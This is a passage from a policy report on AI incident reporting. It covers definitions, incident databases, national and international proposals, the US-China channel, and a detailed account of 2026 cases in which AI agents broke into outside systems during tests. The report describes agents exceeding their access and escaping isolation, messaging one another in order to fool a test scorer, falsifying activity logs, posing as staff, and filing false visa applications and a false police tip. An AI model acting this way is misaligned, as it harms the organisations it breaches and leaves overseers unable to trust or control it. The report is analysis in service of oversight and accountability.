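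Governments that agree on a definition still have to decide when one incident ends and another begins. Anthropic's visa applications, for example, could count as one incident or 20. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with how to count the same fault when it appears in many separate deployments of one model.

There are decent arguments for keeping the legal definition narrow. A company that runs thousands of agents may see small departures from instructions every day, and requiring it to report them all would overwhelm the regulator and punish honest companies over paperwork. But reports of frequent small failures are more useful for prevention than reports of rare disasters. A sensible compromise is to require reports of serious harm and make the rest voluntary, which is roughly the current situation for American developers. The weakness of voluntary reporting is that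 each developer decides for itself whether an escape was "significant".

### A common form

The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, including when and where it happened, the type and severity of harm, who was harmed, which industry was involved, and what the AI system was doing. The criteria are meant to make reports comparable across countries while letting each country keep its own laws on who has to report.

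A common form would solve part of the pooling problem even if countries kept collecting different things. In the opening example, if every report stated whether anyone had been harmed, an analyst could set aside the 90 near misses and compare ten incidents with ten. The two countries would then no longer look different just because one of them also collects near misses. But the comparison would cover only the kinds of incident that both countries collect, so the near misses would be left out.

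Agreeing on categories is less urgent than it may seem. Some classification schemes sort incidents by technical cause and others by the harm they did. Sidhu and colleagues argue that several schemes can usefully coexist because they serve different purposes, while conflicting legal definitions create friction because they determine who has which duties.

### Counting incidents from the news

Most of what the public knows about AI incidents comes from journalism. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor (AIM) searches reputable news media for reports of AI-related harm. Its software picks out relevant articles and groups those about the same event. AIM also includes hazards, so a story about a flaw that hurt nobody may produce an entry.

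The AI Incident Database is independent of governments. Anyone can submit a published report, and editors decide whether to include it. A leaderboard of contributors encourages submissions. The database accepts reports of alleged harm and near harm to people, property or the environment. The Dutch break-in could be added only after the developer, the delivery firm or a journalist made it public.

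The database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford figures cited by Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They also report that AIM shows a sharper rise since January 2025, and they consider both sources an incomplete picture of a growing problem.

Incidents rose by 55%, from 233 to 362, but judging whether risk rose also requires knowing how much more people used AI. Incidents per unit of use fell by 22% if use doubled over the year, but rose by 24% if use grew by a quarter. Nobody has a good measure of use for this purpose, because a count of users treats an agent that works unattended for a day the same as a chatbot that answers one question, even though the agent has many more chances to do damage.

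The numerator, the count of recorded incidents, is also unreliable. Newspapers may print more stories about AI because readers are more interested in it, or fewer about fake videos because these have become ordinary. Editors add entries to the databases when they have time. As with pilots' reports to NASA, the count can change because of who is looking, even if the number of incidents does not. The databases are good for finding cases and for showing that a particular kind of failure has happened, but they cannot show whether AI is becoming safer.

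Press-based counts also miss what happens inside companies. The companies' own automatic monitors miss many incidents too, and developers learn of some failures only when a customer complains. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, had reported 38.3% of the incidents.

Compulsory reports should eventually supply some figures that do not depend on journalists. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary of critical safety incidents. The definition of such incidents is narrow, however, so a summary could list none even if many harmless escapes had occurred.

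### How many countries have a reporting system

Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions, including the European Union, that they call AI middle powers. None has its own frontier developer, but each matters as a market or because others copy its rules. The researchers read laws, guidance and strategies up to 30 July 2026, and recorded both rules and confirmed gaps in incident reporting, risk assessment, testing and prohibited uses. Eleven jurisdictions had at least nominal coverage of all four areas, but only five had more than one provision in each.

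Existing rules often use reporting channels from older systems. A bank may have to tell its financial regulator when software fails, and a hospital may have to report a faulty medical device. If the same model caused both failures, neither regulator would necessarily know about the other failure, and the model's developer might not have to report to either regulator. Across all four areas, 22% of provisions were in binding law.

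They also found gaps in these countries' rules that other researchers had already found in California's and the EU's laws. No rule required companies to report near misses. None provided a way to add up related incidents that were each too small to report, such as an agent making a thousand wrongful payments of $20. Nor could a reporter get a case handled sooner on the grounds that the harm would be irreversible. California has the same gaps even though it has frontier developers, so a lack of such companies does not explain them.

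The World Internet Conference's November 2026 assessment of 24 countries supports this. One of its 22 indicators was whether a country had mechanisms for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Fewer than 30% of the countries, or seven at most, had relatively stable arrangements. The assessment used only public information, so a country that exchanges reports in secret would have scored badly. It also covered only the period up to the end of August, before the American guidance came out.

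The conference's report defines an AI incident almost as the OECD does, as an event that causes harm such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of rights or loss of property. This overlap is encouraging because the conference is a Chinese-led body and China does not belong to the OECD. Both definitions have the same gap, however, because they exclude escapes that cause no harm.

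### The leaders' call of September 2026

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal on 21 September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives its text and lists the first 22 signatories, who came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore, but no one from the United States or China.

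The signatories asked companies to accept mandatory pre-release testing and independent evaluation. They asked UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards and enable verification. They mentioned incidents only briefly, asking governments to strengthen transparency, "including shared reporting of serious safety incidents". The text does not define "serious", name anyone to receive the reports or set a date.

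Singapore took up that half-line three days later, when Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, said that countries could find common ground on testing, incident reporting and communication even though they regulate AI differently (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong brought a more specific proposal to the next meeting.

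### Singapore's pilot

Finland and Norway hosted that meeting online on 28 October, with the European Commission and 22 countries taking part. Wong said that most information about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, but governments and businesses use these models every day and see them fail. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) quotes him as saying, "As users, we ourselves encounter serious failures or near misses". Many of these cases fall below the threshold of any existing law.

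Wong suggested that interested countries start small:

1. agree on a common set of incident categories and on what information to share about each;
2. explore how to collect and exchange the reports securely;
3. test what works and find the practical difficulties, before considering anything wider.

Joining would be voluntary, and small groups of countries from different regions could lead particular tasks. Wong also said that any exchange should respect legitimate security and commercial sensitivities, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026).

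The pilot remained a proposal after the meeting. Finland and Norway announced that experts from interested countries would continue the discussion, but they gave no timetable and did not say in their joint statement that anyone had accepted Wong's idea.

Six national leaders, ten companies and four civil society representatives signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, along with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. The signatories agreed that "tangible and immediate results" were urgently needed in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. Singapore, Google, Meta and xAI were not on the initial list, though the declaration stayed open to others.

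Starting with users is the best part of Singapore's plan. Most countries that would join have no frontier developer they could compel to report, but they have many ministries, hospitals and banks that use the models. Reports from these users would cover American and Chinese models whether or not those two governments took part. They would also be stronger evidence than another system card, because they would be fairly independent of what developers publish about themselves, and a bank that reports a chatbot's failure has no model of its own to protect.

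A bank, however, has customers to protect and may not want its regulator to learn that it gave an AI agent access to accounts. Wong's assurance about sensitive information leaves the experts to decide who holds the reports, whether names are removed before another country sees them, and whether a regulator may use a report against the organisation that sent it. American aviation officials found that pilots would not trust a system run by the body that could punish them, and the same is probably true of banks.

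Users also see only part of the problem, because they can report only on released models and on what they saw those models do. The delivery firm in the invented case could report a strange login but would not know that an AI agent was behind it. Only the developer could add that, but the pilot as Wong described it is built around users' reports.

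## How the AI agent break-ins of 2026 were disclosed

Singapore's pilot would rely on users to report AI failures, but users noticed few of the most serious ones in 2026. Between April and August, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into or misused computer systems that belonged to other companies and to governments, mostly during tests. Only one of the owners, Hugging Face, clearly noticed a break-in without help. The others depended on the developer to tell them, and it was rarely clear that any law required the developer to do so. These cases are the best evidence so far of how well voluntary disclosure works when developers have bad news to report.

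### Six cases and their dates

In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In June, another OpenAI agent, which someone had asked to research medical spending, broke into the website that publishes statistics for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. In May, Google's Gemini models broke into three companies during a test that the security firm Irregular had configured badly. Anthropic's models reached the systems of three organisations in similar tests from April. Anthropic's models also filed the 20 visa applications and the false police tip described above.

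| Case | Event | Developer noticed | Told the owner | Told governments | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | EU (no firm date) | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) |
| OpenAI, Medicare | 19 June | by 12 August | 10 September | 10 September (the owner) | 23 September |
| Google, three companies | May | probably late July | – | – | 18 September |
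| Anthropic, three organisations | from April | after 21 July | by 30 July | – | 30 July |
| Anthropic, visa forms | May and August | – | – | the owner (no firm date) | October |
| Anthropic, police tip | 18 July | late September | early October | early October (the owner) | 9 October |

A dash means that there is no firm date. The delays work out as follows.

| Case | Event to discovery | Discovery to notice | Event to publication | Who brought it out |
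|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 9 days | same day | 5 days | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Medicare | up to 54 days | at least 29 days | 96 days | Australia's prime minister |
| Google, three companies | 2 to 3 months | – | 110 to 140 days | *The Wall Street Journal* |
| Anthropic, three organisations | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | 9 days at most | 91 to 120 days for the earliest | Anthropic |
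| Anthropic, visa forms | – | – | about 5 months for the first | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, police tip | about 10 weeks | 2 weeks at most | 83 days | Philadelphia police |

Where the dates are firm enough to compare, developers usually took longer to discover an incident than to report it. Anthropic took about ten weeks to find the police tip and at most two weeks to report it. A 15-day limit like California's, which starts at discovery, would have made more difference in the Medicare case, where it would have expired by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Australia. But the discovery dates come from the developers, and outsiders usually cannot check them.

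### Hugging Face publishes first

Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, within days of the intrusion. The company said an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack from start to finish. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

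OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an alarm on OpenAI's network led its staff to files containing stolen Hugging Face passwords and keys. They told Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI publicly named itself on 21 July.

One day from discovery to publication is fast, but by then OpenAI had little chance of keeping the incident secret. Hugging Face had already published, the police had a complaint, and Hugging Face's investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server. In the earlier example of a government deciding whether to admit a nuclear accident, silence was the better choice only if the chance of exposure was below 40%, and OpenAI's chance of exposure was probably much higher. Its prompt admission is therefore weak evidence of what it would do about an incident that nobody else had seen.

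Anthropic's first disclosure is better evidence of voluntary reporting. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It found three cases, the earliest from April, and published them on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic contacted all three organisations, and that the two it reached had not detected anything. Anthropic could perhaps have kept quiet, although Irregular also knew about the tests and journalists were by then asking every developer about similar cases.

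One company's disclosure led to another's within nine days. Advocates of confidence-building measures hope for roughly this kind of response, and it happened without an agreement, though Google did not follow with a disclosure of its own.

### Google waits for a journalist

Google confirmed the Gemini break-ins on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, that the company waited nearly two months to tell the public. The break-ins took place in May, so the two months presumably run from when Google found out, which would be late July. Kerns (2026) writes in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that the models reportedly took no information from the companies' systems.

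Until then Google had been one of the few large AI developers without a disclosed security lapse, as Sabin (2026) points out in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. Google's models had broken into as many companies as Anthropic's had, but a reader comparing the three developers in August might reasonably have concluded that Google was the most careful, because only the other two had admitted to break-ins.

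Outsiders can't tell whether a silent company has bad news or no news, a problem Ronald Dye identified in 1985. In his model they know how common bad news is, but here they had little idea. According to The Decoder, the research group METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies before these six, so the six are probably a small and unrepresentative sample. If customers and officials judge developers by the number of incidents they admit to, the candid ones will look worst.

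### An email to a public inbox

The Medicare case has the most complete timeline because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the government's correspondence and a minister tabled almost 100 pages of it in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes their contents.

OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, at 2.42 am Australian time, the team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, about a "security vulnerability". It used an address where the public can report flaws. Staff found the email about 35 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and then spent several days confirming the flaw. The news reached the prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI safety institute nine days after the email was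 sent.

Australian officials were also slow, but they account for only nine of the 92 days between the break-in and the day the prime minister's office heard about it. The form of the notice made the delay worse. It was an email about a vulnerability, which would alert a security team to a weakness but would not alert the government that an American company's AI agent had already exploited it.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI also treated the software flaw differently from the agents' behaviour. On 5 July its staff discovered that agents had taken control of a piece of software on its internal network, and the next day they reported the flaw to the software's maker. The public heard about the agents' behaviour more than two weeks later, after the break-in at Hugging Face. Security engineers have had decades to develop habits for disclosing software flaws, but they had no comparable habit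 for disclosing what an agent had done.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the break-in public in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). The tabled messages also show that government staff had worried that OpenAI might announce the break-in before they were ready. OpenAI said that the agent had not reached any patient records and that the exposed material was aggregate data and file names (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'*).

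OpenAI later apologised to Australia. Fischer and Presta report that it admitted it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. That is the right lesson, and it matches the nuclear notification convention, which requires a short notice first and details later.

The timing also makes OpenAI's openness about Hugging Face look less impressive. On 26 August it published a long technical report on that incident, saying it wanted to share lessons with the industry. Its security team had logged the Medicare break-in at least two weeks earlier, but Australia did not hear of it until two weeks after the report. Publishing the report therefore did not mean that OpenAI now told people about all its break-ins.

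### Anthropic, the State Department and the police

Anthropic's models submitted one visa application in May and nineteen in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), and officials had processed none of them when the episode came to light. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. The August applications suggest that nobody at the company had noticed the one in May.

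The false tip, about an unsolved murder, reached the Philadelphia police on 18 July, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the police announced the tip on 9 October, after Anthropic had told them about it, and criticised the company for the two-month delay.

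Much of that criticism was about how long Anthropic took to find the tip, since it went to the police fairly soon after finding it. But a false lead left on file causes a detective the same problem whether the company hid it or missed it.

### Two accounts of the Hugging Face case

OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the same day that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune (2026). The two documents cover different material.

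The most useful part of OpenAI's account is its list of warnings that staff saw but did not act on sufficiently:

- around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they should not have;
- on 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced it to a hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop the test;
- on 5 July, staff found that agents had taken over the internal software mentioned above, and took it offline;
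- on 7 July, the hacking tests resumed, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

OpenAI concedes that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines, downloaded four private collections of source code and stored material in an account at another company, which it does not name. The delay before publication is 56 days instead of one if it is counted from 26 May, when someone at OpenAI first saw the behaviour.

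Few outsiders could have discovered the warnings that OpenAI missed, which Axios reported under the headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A company that wanted only good publicity would have left them out, so the admission makes the rest of OpenAI's report more believable. But no outsider has confirmed that its list of missed warnings is complete.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on the agents. Two METR staff and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents that were each supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents' aim was mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and less to steal the answers. About 95%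 of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

The investigators also found that the agents had falsified entries in at least 7% of their activity logs. The falsified entries were all small experiments and were easy to spot. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), who took part for Redwood and summarised the investigation under the same title, adds that the agents were targeting the scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

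### What METR could not examine

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything METR read was from 7 July or later. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why. OpenAI proposed one of them, which asked whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

That left out most of what a rival or a regulator would want to know:

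- whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate;
- how far the agents had got into Hugging Face's and OpenAI's systems;
- how training had produced the behaviour, and whether it was part of a wider pattern;
- whether OpenAI had investigated properly and was fixing the right things;
- the earlier incidents in training, and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own computers on 19 July.

METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. METR separately confirmed much of what the agents did, but OpenAI is the only source for the list of missed warnings.

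The investigators also could not run the main research model, which OpenAI had locked away, and had to ask for data instead of searching OpenAI's systems directly. The logs were too long to read, so the investigators had AI agents analyse them, mainly using GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had powered about 5% of the attacking agents. METR did not notice the model lying, but says it cannot rule this out.

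OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published version, except a description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR states on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. This statement is sensible because it lets readers trust the redacted document as far as they trust METR. METR took no payment but accepted computing credits worth about $400,000, which it used for the analysis.

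METR's staff knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They write that this affected some of their judgement calls during editing, though they stand by their conclusions. Any investigator who needs an invitation has this problem. Foreign experts in an air-crash investigation don't need to worry about being asked back, because the host country has to admit them and publish their objections.

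Even so, the outsiders improved the evidence. OpenAI first gave them about 285 logs. After they wrote in drafts of their report that the evidence had gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them roughly 1,000 more logs, which led them to revise their account substantially.

The terms for investigators have since become more generous. For its three cases, Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR eight weeks, with an option to extend, and access to records from outside the period of the incidents. It also allows employees to share confidential information with METR. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked Anthropic to commit to a report as deep as OpenAI's. People can now hold Anthropic to OpenAI's standard for how much to publish, and OpenAI to Anthropic's standard for how much an investigator may see.

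### Tester and target both publish

In October, the testing firm Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and tried to break in. At one point they posed as Epoch staff. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, but they returned to the real one twice. Both organisations published accounts of the incident on 13 November.

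In *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, Neely (2026) describes the disclosures by Trajectory and Epoch. Trajectory admitted, among other things, that oversight had lapsed while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch proposed that testers should, at minimum, get the target's informed consent beforehand, monitor the test while it runs, and report fully afterwards. Neely, a business adviser, thinks both sides stayed honest because each was certain the other would publish.

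The argument is sound but limited. A tester that plays down an attack takes a risk if the target has its own server logs and a publication date. The same was true of OpenAI and Hugging Face, whose records both show that the agents lost access on 13 July. But this check works only if the target noticed the attack, or at least has the records to reconstruct it, and is willing to talk. Anthropic did not name any of its three targets, and the two it managed to reach in July had noticed nothing. Trajectory and Epoch also had less to lose from disclosure than a frontier developer, since the agents did no harm and both organisations depend on a reputation for honest testing.

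### California and the European Union respond

California's law on reporting AI incidents had been in force for six months when the agents broke into Hugging Face. Officials said the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research institute GovAI. This follows from the law's narrow definition of an incident. Fischer and Presta write that no break-out so far has clearly met that definition.

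California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in to the state but now has to defend itself in court over it. A company in the same position next year would have reason to fear telling the state about a break-in it isn't obliged to report.

OpenAI did notify European authorities about the Hugging Face incident. But the EU's AI Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered to be insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays an October story from Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said the requests covered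 security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

The Office gained the power to enforce these rules only on 2 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates its first formal requests to 24 August. If those are the requests Virkkunen was describing, the Office was judging what OpenAI had handed over before OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August.

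Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover it, since nobody was hurt and no property was seriously damaged. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding.

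The uncertainty already affects reporting. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report about a separate incident known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. An unclear rule gives developers a reason not to report, because a report brings questions and a developer that doesn't file one can say that the rule never applied.

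Still, the EU's inquiry lets the AI Office choose the subject and ask follow-up questions, which none of the voluntary disclosures allowed. METR had to agree its questions with OpenAI in advance.

### Candour and liability

Lawyers have good reasons to discourage the candid reports that others want. To win a negligence case, a plaintiff typically has to prove that the defendant could have foreseen the harm and failed to take reasonable care. OpenAI's list of missed warnings could be used as evidence on both points almost as written. Nothing suggests that California needed the report to sue, but any company lawyer who reads the list and the lawsuit together will conclude that publishing such a report adds legal risk.

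OpenAI seems to have taken precautions to keep its investigation confidential. It describes its outside lawyers as key partners in the response, and the experts who assisted them included CrowdStrike, a security firm that OpenAI engaged to check key findings. Companies often have experts assist their lawyers in this way because American courts may then treat the experts' work as confidential. OpenAI published a summary of the findings, but the underlying work may never be released.

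The risk of liability can also encourage disclosure, because a company that expects a lawsuit anyway may prefer to publish its own version first. It gives companies a reason to prevent further break-ins as well. But the risk under American law is currently small. Fischer and Presta note that the main federal law against hacking requires proof that someone intended to get into a computer without permission, which is hard to establish when an agent acted on its own.

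### GovAI's seven recommendations

The GovAI brief, which Zaheed Kara wrote in September 2026, argues that American states and the EU should rewrite their reporting rules. It points out that the public had heard of the recent incidents only through independent researchers, government testers, the companies that were breached and the developers themselves. Kara recommends:

1. making reports of near misses compulsory;
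2. covering incidents during training, testing and internal use;
3. having outsiders investigate any incident or near miss that is serious enough;
4. making it easier to trace an agent to its operator;
5. specifying which data developers must preserve;
6. piloting safe harbours, to encourage early and candid reports;
7. requiring developers to plan how they will fix failures, checking that they do, and sharing the lessons across the industry.

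Most of these correspond to something that went wrong in 2026. With better tracing, Hugging Face would have known several days sooner who had attacked it. An investigation required by law could have covered the safeguards and repairs that METR had to leave out.

The first two recommendations together would have had the largest effect. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over internal software during testing. They had not yet harmed anyone outside the company, so this was a near miss. With a 72-hour deadline, a report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A regulator would probably not have acted in three days, but the staff writing the report would have had to explain why the tests had resumed on 7 July, and somebody senior might also have asked why. OpenAI acknowledges that its leaders responsible for incident response did not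 understand at the time how significant the agents' messages to one another were.

### Do safe harbours shield negligence?

The sixth recommendation, a safe harbour for AI developers, is the most contested. It would work much like the immunity that pilots get for reporting honest mistakes. The objection is that a company that tests dangerous agents carelessly could escape punishment by reporting the incident, and would then have less reason to be careful the next time.

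A small calculation shows that the objection has merit. Suppose a developer can pay 2 units for a precaution that cuts the chance of a break-in from 50% to 20%. The penalty for a break-in is 20, but the authorities find out only 40% of the time unless the developer reports it. After a break-in, silence costs 8 on average and reporting costs 20, so the developer stays silent. The precaution cuts the chance of a break-in by 30 percentage points, which saves 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 on average. This is more than the 2 it costs, so the developer still takes it.

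Now a safe harbour lowers the penalty to 5 for developers that report break-ins. The developer loses less by reporting than by staying silent, so the authorities hear about every break-in. But the precaution now reduces the expected penalty by only 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, so the developer drops it and more break-ins occur.

The solution is to punish concealment more heavily at the same time. If the penalty is 40 for a hidden break-in and 12 for a reported one, a developer that stays silent faces an average penalty of 16, so it still prefers to report. The precaution lowers its expected penalty by 0.3 × 12 = 3.6, so it takes the precaution as well. A safe harbour therefore needs to be paired with a serious penalty for concealment, as in aviation. American developers currently have no clear federal duty to report, and so face no penalty for failing to do so. A safe harbour on its own would have little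 penalty to reduce.

The calculation leaves out what other companies learn from a report, which is an argument for safe harbours. It also leaves out the victims. A rule could protect a developer from fines while leaving Hugging Face or Services Australia free to sue, but the developer's lawyers would still worry about disclosing too much. Lawmakers could bar the report itself from being used as evidence and let victims prove their case by other means, although the most important evidence is usually on the developer's servers.

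The Hugging Face case is the hardest for supporters of protecting companies that report incidents. OpenAI told the victim on the day it made the connection, so it would have met any reasonable deadline, but its staff had been seeing warnings since May. An exception for gross negligence would deal with this in principle, but nobody could say in advance whether resuming the tests on 7 July was grossly negligent or an ordinary mistake. A company that isn't sure it is protected will write a cautious report.

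Reporting near misses avoids most of this difficulty, because there is no victim to compensate and usually little to punish. A pilot that began with near misses would have covered OpenAI's discovery of 5 July but not the break-in at Hugging Face. It would have given OpenAI a reason to report while there was still time to prevent a break-in.

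## The incident channel between the United States and China

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, partly to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. When OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's Medicare website, the Australian prime minister could complain to the company's chief executive. If the agent had broken into a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would first have had to decide whether the break-in was an accident or an American attack. The two governments have published very little about how the channel will work.

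### From trade talks to a state visit

The two countries agreed to hold government talks on AI after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to *美财长大放厥词* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网). The main American negotiator was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that he doubted there would be any talks if China were ahead. In June he called a Chinese lead the biggest risk in AI. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that in September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race.

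On 20 September Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the American proposal, under which each government would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent presented this as a way to communicate, not as any kind of treaty. Greer said that American export controls on AI chips were not up for discussion, although Chinese officials have consistently wanted to reopen the issue.

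The Chinese side did not accept that day. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive, and China's trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, called them "not bad". On 24 September the Chinese commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

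President Xi Jinping visited the United States from 23 to 25 September, and he and Trump approved a regular dialogue and an incident channel. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

CNN reported the same month that a faulty AI analysis had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. Neither government's text on the channel mentions the episode, and American and Chinese officials had been discussing AI guardrails since May, so the episode may not be the reason for the channel.

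### Two texts for one agreement

The White House published its version late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own a day later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the full Chinese list.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
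| Subject | risks and benefits related to SI | risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text does not use the term. The difference may be harmless, since the administration uses the term for AI in general, but Bessent later talked about advanced models in particular. A Chinese official could think that the channel covers a failure in an older system that runs a port, while an American official might not.

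In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing models before release and in keeping people in charge of the technology (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). The channel would let either country promptly alert the other to serious incidents "involving its models". China's public summary did not list these subjects, so they are best read as American expectations.

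The phrase "its models" could mean models that a country's companies built or models that someone is running on its territory, and those are different sets of incidents. Chinese companies publish the weights of some of their best models, and anyone can run them. If a criminal gang in a third country uses a Chinese model to attack an American hospital, the Chinese government may know less about the attack than the hospital does.

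The threshold has also shifted. The American proposal in September covered national security events, the leaders' texts covered "incidents" without qualification, and by November Bessent was referring to serious incidents. Nobody has published definitions of these terms. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements also did not specify who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. The only deadline is "promptly", which, like "forthwith" in the nuclear notification convention, does not specify a number of hours.

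It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. By 17 November the governments had announced no separate date for it, and accounts of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen two days later report what the two presidents said but do not describe a session of the dialogue. The presidents' conversation about AI may have been the exchange, but if so, it probably did little to settle practical questions such as who would answer calls.

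### The leaders in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but he said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

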